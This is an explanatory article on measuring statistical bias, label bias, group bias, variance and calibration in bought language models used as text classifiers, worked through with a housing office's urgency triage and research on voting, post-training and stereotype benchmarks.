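# Measuring bias and variance in off-the-shelf language models used as classifiers

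## Using a ready-made language model as a classifier

Text classification means giving each piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, complaint or enquiry, or one of seventy-seven reasons for writing to a bank. A system that does this is a classifier. The traditional way to build one is to collect many texts, pay people to label them, and fit a statistical model to the labelled texts. With a large language model, the user can skip these steps. A language model is a neural network that its developer first trains to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, the corpus. After this stage, called pre-training, comes post-training, in which the developer trains the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. Because the finished model can respond to a written description of a task, someone with no labelled texts can describe the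 labels in plain words and start sorting.

Using a ready-made language model saves labelling but does not guarantee a better classifier. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) tested several small and mid-size models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on selecting articles for medical literature reviews on 15 topics. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it found relevant articles while excluding irrelevant ones. The language models averaged a little over 0.4 from a description alone and nearly 0.5 when the request included some worked examples. Naïve Bayes, an old method based on word counts, reached 0.5, and a well-tuned random forest (a large collection of decision trees) reached 0.55. Both needed labelled training data.

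Most organisations that sort text with a language model use an off-the-shelf one, meaning a model whose training they did not control. Suppose a housing office buys access to one and uses it to mark tenants' messages "urgent" or "not urgent". Urgent messages go to the repair team on call, and the rest wait for the weekly round. All the messages are in English, but English is a second language for some tenants. The office cannot inspect the model's training, so it has to test the model to find out whether it makes regular errors or labels the same message differently on different days.

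### Four ways to get a label

The most obvious method is to let the model generate an answer. The office writes a prompt, the input text for the model, containing a description of the task, the two labels, the tenant's message and a request to reply with one label only. A prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains some. Ordinary software then searches the reply for the label. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, call this method indirect because the user has to phrase a decision as a prompt, extract the answer from generated text and pay for every word generated, usually without getting a trustworthy probability. A bare label also leaves the user nothing to adjust. If the office finds that it is missing emergencies, it can only rewrite the prompt to ask for more caution, which may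 not work. Proboszcz and Cichosz regard this as a severe drawback when a label triggers a costly action. The prompt can ask for a number from 0 to 100 instead, but the model generates that number as text too, and it need not match how often the model is right.

A second method reads the probabilities of the label words. Before a language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The office can list the labels in the prompt as A for "urgent" and B for "not urgent", and look at those probabilities without letting the model write anything. If A gets 0.60, B gets 0.38 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.02, dropping the others and rescaling gives "urgent" a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.38), or about 0.61. The dropped tokens usually hold little of the probability. When Deußer and colleagues read two downloadable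 models this way, the permitted codes typically held 99.7% or more. The method only works if the vendor releases the probabilities. Its result can also differ from the generated answer, because the most probable option at the first token is not always the one the same model would go on to write. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) attributes this finding to earlier research on instruction-following models.

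Typed decision models package this kind of reading as a product. The user supplies a text or record, a question about it and a list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating text. The name dates from the autumn of 2026. On 15 September, TypeSafe AI released a commercial model called Jev. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), presented it as the first of a new class built for fast decisions inside software. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question: "Choice" picks from a list, "Score" places the text on a graded scale, and "Noul" gives the probability that a statement is true. The housing office could ask whether a message describes a fault that needs attention today and get back 0.83. On 22 October, OpenAI put a comparable service on general sale, announced in *Build more responsive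 apps with the Decisions API* (2026). By November, one public leaderboard listed about 150 open models of the same kind, according to Rastogi and Saravia (2026) in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*.

The arithmetic is short. In the definition that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out, the model computes a score *z* for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

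*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) / Σₗ exp(*z*ₗ / *T*)

Here *T*, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how evenly probability is spread across the labels. With scores of 2 for "urgent" and 0 for "not urgent", a temperature of 1 gives "urgent" a probability of 0.88, and a temperature of 2 gives it 0.73. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not which label has the highest one.

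TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, weights or training data, so nobody outside the company can say how it computes its scores. The open models are closely related to the label-word method. Rastogi and Saravia trained five scoring mechanisms on top of the same small language model, one of which used only the model's own probabilities for the option letters. All five reached between 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy on the kinds of text they had trained on. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that ordinary instruction-following models perform comparably to Jev when their option probabilities are used as scores. Much of what researchers had learned about label probabilities should therefore still apply.

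The remaining method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the simple version, the office computes an embedding for the message and one for each label's description, then assigns the label whose embedding is closer to the message's. Alternatively, staff label a few hundred old messages, and the office fits a simple classifier to their embeddings. This classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a cut-off. The embedding model itself does not change. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared the simple version with other methods on 22 English datasets and found that embedding models offered the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. A fitted classifier adds a complication, because its mistakes come partly from the bought model and partly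 from the office's own labels.

### What an agent adds

Many organisations now use the model as part of an agent, which combines a language model with instructions, and often with tools and memory, and takes steps before it gives a label. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual parts. Software reformats the incoming message, may screen it for harmful content, and adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the tenant never sees. The model plans what to do. It may then consult a memory of earlier cases, call outside tools or exchange messages with other agents, for one round or many, before a last check on the output.

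For the housing office, this could mean that the agent looks up the tenant's earlier reports, checks the forecast for frost, has a second model tidy up the English, and then answers "urgent". Each step may improve the label or make it worse. The second model could drop the word "again" from "the boiler is leaking again", and a record of two false alarms could lead the agent to underrate a real emergency. The same message may also get different labels on Monday and Friday because the agent's memory has changed in between. A test of the bare model therefore covers only one component of the system the office runs.

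### What the user controls

The office controls its instructions, the names and descriptions of its labels, any solved examples in the prompt, and, if it has probabilities, the threshold above which a message counts as urgent. The usual threshold of 50% is only a convention, and the choice deserves more thought than it often gets. Suppose a missed emergency costs ten times as much as a needless call-out. If a message has probability *p* of being urgent, then marking it "urgent" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, measured in needless call-outs, and leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of 10*p*. Marking it has the lower expected cost when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the office kept the threshold at 50%, it would leave many emergencies in the weekly queue.

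The office doesn't control the model's training corpus or post-training. If the model is hosted, the office doesn't control the version either. The vendor can replace the model without changing the product name, and last month's test results then describe a model the office no longer uses. Some vendors let customers request a particular version, as Deußer and colleagues did when they fixed all their requests to one release of Jev. The vendor also chooses the hardware and the number format, which affect numerical precision. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding errors are tiny but can change the label of a case that sits almost exactly between two labels. An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines controls the version and the precision, but still not the training it came with.

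### Bias, variance and calibration

People use the word "bias" for at least three different faults in a classifier, and a test for one can miss the others.

Statistical bias is error that remains after averaging over repeated or varied requests. Suppose a tenant reports a slow leak above a fuse box, which staff would call urgent. The office has a language model classify the message twenty times, with slightly different instructions each time, and gets "not urgent" eighteen times. More requests would not correct the error, because the average is wrong.

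Label bias is a model's preference for some labels regardless of the input. If the office lists "urgent" first in its prompt, for example, the model might mark 31% of a week's tenant messages urgent. Reversing the two labels and running the same messages again might lower the share to 22%. Such effects are well known. Tang and Zheng cite studies in which label probabilities shifted with the wording of the labels and the order of the options.

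A model shows group bias when its decisions or errors differ between groups of people in ways the task does not justify. One tenant writes, "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling and the light is sparking." Another writes, "In kitchen water come from up, lamp make sparks." A repair officer would send someone to both. If the model marks only the first message urgent, and does the same across many such pairs, tenants who write in a second language get worse service for the same fault.

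Whether a difference between groups is justified depends on which statistic is compared. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define group fairness as rough equality between groups on a chosen statistic *M*, meaning that |*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G*′)| ≤ ε for any two groups *G* and *G*′ and a small tolerance ε. They stress that the choice of *M* is subjective. The office might compare the share of messages marked urgent, or the share of real emergencies missed. If second-language tenants live in the older blocks with worse pipes, their messages ought to be marked urgent more often, and equal shares would suggest a problem. Equal rates of missed emergencies are a more sensible requirement here.

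These faults can occur separately. A model that overlooks slow leaks equally often for everyone has statistical bias but no group bias. The faults can also contribute to one another. A preference for "not urgent" may cause most of its errors on messages whose wording gives the model less information, and people writing in a second language may send a disproportionate share of those messages.

Variance is the spread of a model's answers to the same case across repeated or varied requests. If a model labels a tenant's repair message "urgent" in seven of ten requests and "not urgent" in the other three, whether the repair is treated as urgent depends partly on chance. Taking a majority vote over many requests reduces variance but does not correct statistical bias, which is the practical reason for distinguishing the two.

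A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, of the messages to which it assigns an 80% chance of being urgent, about 80% should be urgent. The 9% threshold above makes sense only if the model is calibrated. But even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for sorting messages. If 30% of messages are urgent, a model that assigns every message a 30% chance of being urgent is calibrated but doesn't distinguish urgent messages from the rest.

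### Four families of measures

Researchers have proposed many measures of these faults, which are easiest to sort by the access to the model that they require. Gallegos and colleagues divide measures of bias into those that use a model's embeddings, those that use the probabilities it assigns to words, and those that use the text it generates. Surveys usually list these three and treat task outcomes separately. Measures of a model's representations or text preferences are called intrinsic, and measures of its decisions in a task are called extrinsic. Someone who has bought a classifier cares most about its decisions, so the table starts with extrinsic measures.

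| Family | What it needs | What the housing office might do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The model's labels, with labelled cases or matched pairs (two inputs identical except for one feature that should not matter) | Compare the labels with staff judgements, or submit the same fault in first-language and second-language English |
| Embedding-based | Embeddings of words or texts | Check whether second-language phrasing lies further from "emergency" than first-language phrasing does |
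| Probability-based | Probabilities of labels or words | See how far the probability of "urgent" moves when only the phrasing changes |
| Generation-based | Generated text | Have the model write replies to both kinds of tenant and compare their tone and content |

The product often determines which of these measures a user can apply. Jev returns probabilities but neither embeddings nor text, while a chat service that returns only text rules out the embedding-based measures and usually the probability-based ones too. Empirical measures work with any product, because every classifier gives a label, but they require the office's staff to read a few hundred messages and agree on which ones were urgent.

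## What bias and variance mean when the model is already trained

Statisticians developed bias and variance for people who train their own models and want to know how the predictions would change if the same method learned from a different sample of data. A housing office that buys a finished model can't retrain it on another sample, so it has to average over something else. The arithmetic also changes when the model outputs labels instead of numbers, and asking it several times can then make the results less accurate.

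### The classical decomposition

Suppose the office did train its own small model to score messages from 0 to 1, where 1 means urgent. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, analysed the error of such a model on one input, averaged over all the training sets of a given size that its builder might have collected. Write *y* for the correct answer and *f* for the prediction, which depends on the training set. The expected squared error is then

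E[(*y* − *f*)²] = (*f̄* − *ȳ*)² + E[(*f* − *f̄*)²] + E[(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *f̄* is the average prediction over training sets and *ȳ* is the average correct answer for that input. The terms on the right are squared bias, variance and noise. Noise is disagreement among the correct answers for the same input, and no model can remove it.

For example, if 80% of the repair staff would call a message urgent, *ȳ* is 0.8. Suppose three equally likely training sets would give models that score the message 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average score is 0.6, so the squared bias is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The variance is about 0.007 and the noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of about 0.207.

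Developers can trade bias against variance. Geman and colleagues explain that a network too small for its task has high bias because it cannot represent the right answer, while a very flexible one fits the noise in its training data and needs a lot of data to bring its variance down.

### What can vary when the model is fixed

The buyer gets one model from one training set. If the office in the example had bought the model that scores 0.5, the squared bias would be 0.09 and the variance zero. Averaged over the three models it might have bought, the squared bias is about 0.047, which is the old squared bias of 0.04 plus the old variance of 0.007. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove that, in general, estimates from a single training set overstate bias and understate variance by the same amount. A researcher studying a training method has to correct for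 this. The office doesn't, because if an accident of training makes its model overlook slow leaks, the model will overlook them every day.

Variance returns once the office varies its requests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, kept the classical formulas but took the averages over repeated requests to a fixed model. For multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they combined ten random sets of solved examples with three samples for each set, which gave 30 answers per question. The office has more options than that:

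| What the office varies | An error that then counts as variance |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same request | A chance choice of token tips a borderline message |
| Wording of the instructions | "Needs attention today" catches a leak that "emergency" misses |
| Order of the options | The model favours whichever label comes first |
| Version of the model | An update introduces a mistake or removes one |
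| Choice of model | One vendor's model overlooks a fault that others catch |

The effect of anything the office holds fixed counts as bias. If the office always lists "urgent" first, a preference for the first option pushes every answer toward "urgent". Shuffling the order turns the same preference into variance, which averaging can remove. A model's variance is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states what was varied.

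### Errors that are simply right or wrong

Squared error suits scores and probabilities, but nobody can average "urgent" and "not urgent". Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, replaced the average with the "main prediction", which for labels is the most frequent answer. Bias *B* is 0 if the main prediction is correct and 1 if it is wrong. Variance *V* is the share of answers that differ from the main prediction. With two labels, and no disagreement about which is correct, the error rate on one case is

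error = *B* + *cV*, where *c* = +1 if *B* = 0 and *c* = −1 if *B* = 1

Domingos averaged over training sets, but the algebra is the same for repeated requests to one model.

Suppose all the staff consider two messages urgent, one reporting a burst pipe and the other scorch marks around a socket. The model marks the pipe message "urgent" in 60% of runs and the socket message in 30%. For the pipe message, the main prediction is correct, so *B* is 0, *V* is 0.40 and the error rate is 0.40. For the socket message, the main prediction is wrong, so *B* is 1, *V* is 0.30 and the error rate is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Variance lowers the socket message's error rate because the less frequent answers are correct.

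Disagreement among staff adds another term, (2*P* − 1)*N*, where *P* is the share of runs that give the label most staff prefer and *N* is the share of staff who prefer the other label. If one in ten staff would call these messages not urgent, the error rate rises to 0.42 for the pipe message and falls to 0.66 for the socket message, because the model usually labels the socket message not urgent, as the minority of staff do.

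With more than two labels, variance helps less on the cases a model usually gets wrong, because an answer that differs from the main prediction can also be wrong. Suppose a bank's classifier gives one wrong label in 50% of runs, the correct label in 30% and another wrong label in 20%. Half the answers differ from the main prediction, but only three-fifths of those are correct, so the error rate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

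Because the sign of the variance term changes from case to case, a user can't calculate the error rate on a test set by adding average bias and average variance. For the pipe and the socket, average bias is 0.50 and average variance is 0.35. Their sum is 0.85, but the average error rate is 0.55. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem by using only probability-based decompositions to calculate the share of error due to variance. An office that has only labels can report variance separately for cases where the main prediction is right and cases where it is wrong.

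*A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (Zor and Windeatt, 2021) found no universally accepted definition of bias and variance, and some of the alternatives allow negative variance or assign bias to the best possible classifier. The paper favours a scheme by the statistician James, which keeps the ordinary meanings of bias and variance and adds separate terms for the effect of each on the error. For the socket message, the variance would be 0.30 and its effect on the error −0.30. The definitions differ mostly in how they account for the error rate, which is 0.70 either way.

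### Why voting repairs variance and entrenches bias

One way to make answers more stable is to ask the model three times and take the majority answer. If each run is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is correct with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Voting lowers the error rate from 0.40 to 0.352 for the pipe, where *p* is 0.6, but raises it from 0.70 to 0.784 for the socket, where *p* is 0.3.

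Voting across several runs estimates the main prediction, and the estimate improves with more runs. As the number of runs grows, the error rate approaches 0 for the pipe and 1 for the socket, and the variance disappears, leaving only the bias. With a single run, a tenant with a scorched socket has a 30% chance of a prompt visit, and voting pushes that chance toward 0.

Average error across the two messages rises from 0.55 with one run to 0.568 with three and about 0.584 with eleven, then falls slowly towards 0.50. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) explains such reversals by treating a workload as a mixture of easy and hard queries. More runs raise accuracy on the easy queries and lower it on the hard ones, at different rates. With a different mixture, accuracy can rise first and then fall, so a trial with three runs may be a poor guide to accuracy with fifteen.

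You also can't tell from accuracy on a single call how much voting would help. Imagine two models that are each right 60% of the time. One has a 60% chance of being right on every message, so voting can bring its accuracy close to 100%. The other is always right on 60% of messages and always wrong on the rest, so voting doesn't change its accuracy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives limits on the benefit of voting from the average chance of success and the average of the square of that chance. The average square is the rate at which two calls on the same message are both correct, which is 36% for the first model here and 60% for the second. The office could estimate this rate by running a set of labelled messages twice. In practice the benefit of voting may be small. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that three-call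 voting changed accuracy only slightly in a test on legal documents.

The office could also change the voting rule. If it sends someone whenever any of three runs gives "urgent", the chance of missing the socket falls to 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance of missing the pipe falls to 0.064. This rule also produces more false alarms, since a harmless message that gets "urgent" in 10% of single runs would trigger a visit 27% of the time. It may still be worthwhile if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit.

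If the product returns probabilities, the office can average those instead of counting votes. Hägele and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o4-mini on hard science questions, averaging up to 32 answers at a time. The variance fell in proportion to one over the number of answers, and the bias did not change.

The result depends partly on how one measures error. Squared error on probabilities behaves in the classical way, but developers often use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Gupta and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, ordinary averaging can raise or lower the bias, while averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling leaves it unchanged. Suppose runs give "urgent" a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The ordinary average is 0.70 and the logarithmic one is 0.75, so the ordinary average is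 worse if the message is urgent and better if it isn't. In their experiments on image classifiers, ordinary averaging usually reduced bias, but they were combining separately trained networks, which is closer to using several models than to running one model several times.

### When answers share their errors

The voting sums assumed that runs fail independently once the message and the model are fixed. That is reasonable for repeated samples from one model. It is less so for three vendors' models that learned from much of the same web text. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, published in April, give a formula for the mean squared error (MSE) of an average of *k* numerical answers:

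MSE = *μ*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

The bias *μ* is the average amount by which answers miss the target. *V* is the variance of a single answer around its own average. The correlation *γ* between two answers' deviations from that average is 0 if the deviations are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula follows from adding the variances of *k* answers and the covariances of all the pairs, then dividing by *k*².

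With a bias of 0.1, a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.5, one answer has an error of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05. Averaging ten answers reduces it to 0.032. More answers can't reduce it below 0.03, because the squared bias of 0.01 and the shared variance of 0.02 don't depend on *k*. At this correlation, averaging unlimited answers removes only as much variance as averaging two independent ones. If the correlation were 0, ten answers would reduce the error to 0.014.

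Amin and colleagues used the formula to compare people with language models at perspective-taking, their term for estimating what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. About 55 women and 55 men in the United States had rated each of the 120 comments for themselves, as had about 15 non-binary people. The share in each group who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the correct answer. Other people then estimated those shares without seeing the ratings, and so did models from several families, ranging from one billion parameters to the largest commercial systems.

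For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than one person's estimate. People tended to guess too low. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average rating from three to five women.

That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a single rating is a very crude estimate of a percentage. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the average of five women's answers has 0.042. A model that was always 20 percentage points off would have a squared error of 0.04, slightly lower than that of the five-woman average. The finding is useful to someone who can afford only a few ratings per comment, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates are precise. The correct answers for non-binary people are also uncertain, because they rest on about 15 ratings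 per comment.

People did worse when estimating for a group they did not belong to, especially women estimating men's judgments. Amin and colleagues suggest that two errors compound when someone has the wrong mix of people in mind and also judges the comment by their own norms. If each error shifts the estimate by 0.1 in the same direction, the squared bias is 0.04, twice the 0.02 the two would contribute separately. The researchers expect less compounding in models, whose errors come from different stages of training, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

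Models differed mainly in bias. Asking the same model repeatedly helped little because its answers hardly varied, and raising the temperature changed little. Combining models from different families gave modest gains, but the combination was often worse than its best member. An organisation using off-the-shelf models would do better to test several and choose the best than to pay for many answers from one.

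On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, error rose for all 16 models as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. But several models did better on young men with no more than a high-school education than on their generation as a whole.

### Reasoning and post-training

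Reasoning before answering did not reliably improve the models' estimates and sometimes made them worse. Amin and colleagues read the written reasoning and found that the models often drifted into judging whether a comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object to it. For a comment that included the phrase "men are trash", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic; the true figure was 89%.

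In these cases the drift pushed estimates down, so whether it helped depended on the model's starting estimate. Across the comments, non-binary raters found 63% toxic on average. Qwen3 8B averaged 79% without reasoning, so the downward shift improved its estimates. Qwen3 32B averaged 61%, already below the raters, so the same shift made its estimates worse. The explanation comes from a preliminary reading of the traces. In the housing office, an agent told to think carefully might similarly apply a dictionary definition of "emergency" when the office wanted to know what its repair staff would do.

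Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B both had more bias and less variance after post-training than as base models, which have had only pre-training. For Gemma, absolute bias on women's judgments rose from 0.009 to 0.098, while variance fell from 0.033 to about 0.001. For Ministral, bias rose from 0.017 to 0.092 and variance fell from 0.008 to 0.0005. The post-trained models still had lower error on a single answer, because the drop in variance outweighed the added bias.

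The formula puts the base version of Gemma ahead once the user averages four independent answers, but it overstates that model's accuracy by assuming that every comment has the same bias. The published bias is an average of signed errors over all the comments, so overestimates cancel underestimates. A model that was 30 points too high on half the comments and 30 points too low on the rest would have a bias of zero by this measure, and averaging more answers would not correct its answer to any single comment. Base models are also awkward to use. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave a usable answer for only 19 of the 120 comments.

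The fall in variance is harder to explain away, and it makes the consistency of a post-trained model a poor sign of its quality.

### Is a group average the right target?

All these calculations need a correct answer to measure against, and Amin and colleagues used a group's average judgment. One can object that a contested label has no single correct answer, so predicting the average well is the wrong goal.

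*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) uses a standard identity to make the case for predicting the average response. If people's responses have mean *μ* and variance *v*, predicting a value *e* gives an expected squared error of *v* + (*μ* − *e*)², so the best single prediction is the mean. But Yang states that matching the mean is not the same as matching the distribution of responses. On a five-point toxicity scale, a comment that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the raters give 1 and half give 5, though a moderator would want to treat the two differently.

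For a yes-or-no label, this part of the objection is weaker, because the share of people who answer yes describes the whole distribution. But you can't tell from the share which people answer yes. Suppose 90% of ground-floor tenants and 30% of upstairs tenants consider a broken entrance lock urgent, which averages to 60% for the building. A model that returns 60% for everyone matches that average but is 30 points too low for the ground floor and 30 points too high for upstairs.

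Amin and colleagues tested for something close to this by checking whether estimates for two groups differed on the same comments where the groups' actual ratings differed. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, human estimates from within each group had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the reasoning models. A model can thus have a low overall error while giving nearly the same answer whichever group the user asks about.

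So the objection still allows averages, but it requires the user to say whose average counts, and statistics can't settle that. Amin and colleagues accept that the people affected need to take part in some decisions, even where a model would estimate their views more cheaply. They also warn that a stable model with the wrong mean can impose one view everywhere.

Urgency is partly a matter of fact. Whether a scorched socket is about to cause a fire doesn't depend on what the housing office's staff think. If they habitually underrate such messages, a model that matches their average perfectly will have no measured bias but will leave the same tenants at risk. Before trusting staff judgments as the standard, the office could sample messages that both the staff and the model marked "not urgent" and look up what the repair crew found.

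## How training the user did not control shapes decisions

The housing office can't change how a developer trained its model, but it helps to know which stage of training caused an error. Errors from pre-training will probably appear in other products built on the same base model, while errors from a vendor's fine-tuning may disappear if the office uses the base model instead.

### Pre-training

Models pick up many of their associations between groups and traits early in pre-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. One of its benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of English sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped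 sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

The score of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, rose most steeply in the first 130,000 training steps, or about 6.8% of pre-training. In a run with closely spaced checkpoints, the score rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps. After the early rise, the score stayed roughly level through the rest of pre-training and through post-training.

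The model's general ability to predict words improved over the same early period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that both changes come from learning which words occur together. To check this, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in samples of the training corpus:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) *P*(*v*))]

*P*(*u*) and *P*(*v*) are the frequencies of the two words, and *P*(*u*, *v*) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. Two words that occur together four times as often as they would by chance have a PMI of 2. One test sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and its partner replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", and did the same for all the other sentence pairs.

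The model was more likely to favour the stereotype in sentence pairs with a larger difference, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training but consistently significant from step 2,000 onward, both in OLMo 2 1B and in Pythia 1B, another open model. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a corpus in which two words often appear together probably contains other expressions of the stereotype too.

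Changing the pre-training corpus changes a model's bias scores, but not in ways a buyer could predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training data. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to 50% on both the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the top-rated tenth of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. A buyer therefore can't tell much about a model's bias from a vendor's assurance that it filtered its data carefully.

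Two models trained on the same data can also differ in bias. Ten versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. On stereotypes about physical appearance, the scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%.

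CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, and that range is a difference of 14 pairs. If every training run had settled every pair by a coin toss, the standard deviation would have been about 5.9 points, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The small number of pairs is enough to explain the spread, which therefore isn't evidence that this kind of stereotype is unusually sensitive to the seed.

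Suppose the office is choosing between two similar models that score 54% and 52% overall. If the seeds matter as much as they did for Pythia, the difference between two training runs has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √2, or about 1.7 points, so a gap of 2 points is unremarkable. For physical appearance, the standard deviation is about 8.4 points, so even a gap of 15 could be due to chance. A vendor can't reliably solve this by picking a good seed, because the seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the one that scored closest on StereoSet. The office would learn more from running both models on its own messages than from comparing these scores.

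Pre-training can also leave a model with label bias. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people, OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters during pre-training and still did after post-training. BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly over the three letters, so a model that always answered B would get a group-bias score near zero. A good score on such a test may only mean that the model's answers depended little on the question.

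### Instruction tuning

The next stage teaches the model to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of this stage from those of pre-training and chance. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice like those psychologists have documented in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, both with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

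The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Training each model on each dataset with three random seeds produced twelve tuned models. If the instruction data determined the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar bias scores, whereas if pre-training did, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

The base model affected the scores more than the instruction data did. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers and calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the models. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models lie closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that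 other people had tuned.

A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so "pre-training" here covers everything settled before tuning.

Tuning also changed some individual biases a lot, such as the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The developers' tuning had raised T5's score for this bias from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the tuned models kept the direction associated with their base model, so the same tuning doesn't have the same effect on every model.

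The random seed had a smaller effect, although some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Products with different names may share biases if they come from the same base model, so the housing office might not correct those biases by taking a vote among the products.

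### Does post-training preserve bias or raise it?

Yahia and colleagues concluded that post-training largely preserves bias. In three families of models, they added noise to the word for a group, such as "Italy", to disrupt the cue for a stereotype. They then restored the model's internal state at one position and layer at a time to see where this brought back the preference for the stereotype. The same positions and layers mattered before and after post-training, and restoration worked about as well when the state came from the other version of the model. The preference changed modestly in strength. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

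Amin and colleagues found that Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 had more bias after post-training. They measured errors in estimating a group's judgments, whereas Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A model could keep all its associations about women and still start to overestimate how many women a comment would offend.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) similarly found that post-training on an unbalanced collection of opinions amplified models' value preferences, but their scores on three social-bias benchmarks did not consistently change with those preferences.

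These results may be easier to understand if we distinguish the information inside a model from how its answer uses that information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal states, could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers could not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

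Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity, *d*′, by 0.34. Sensitivity is the distance between the typical evidence for the two classes, measured in standard deviations, so a lower value means more overlap. Post-training helped on a different task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true. Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until they were post-trained.

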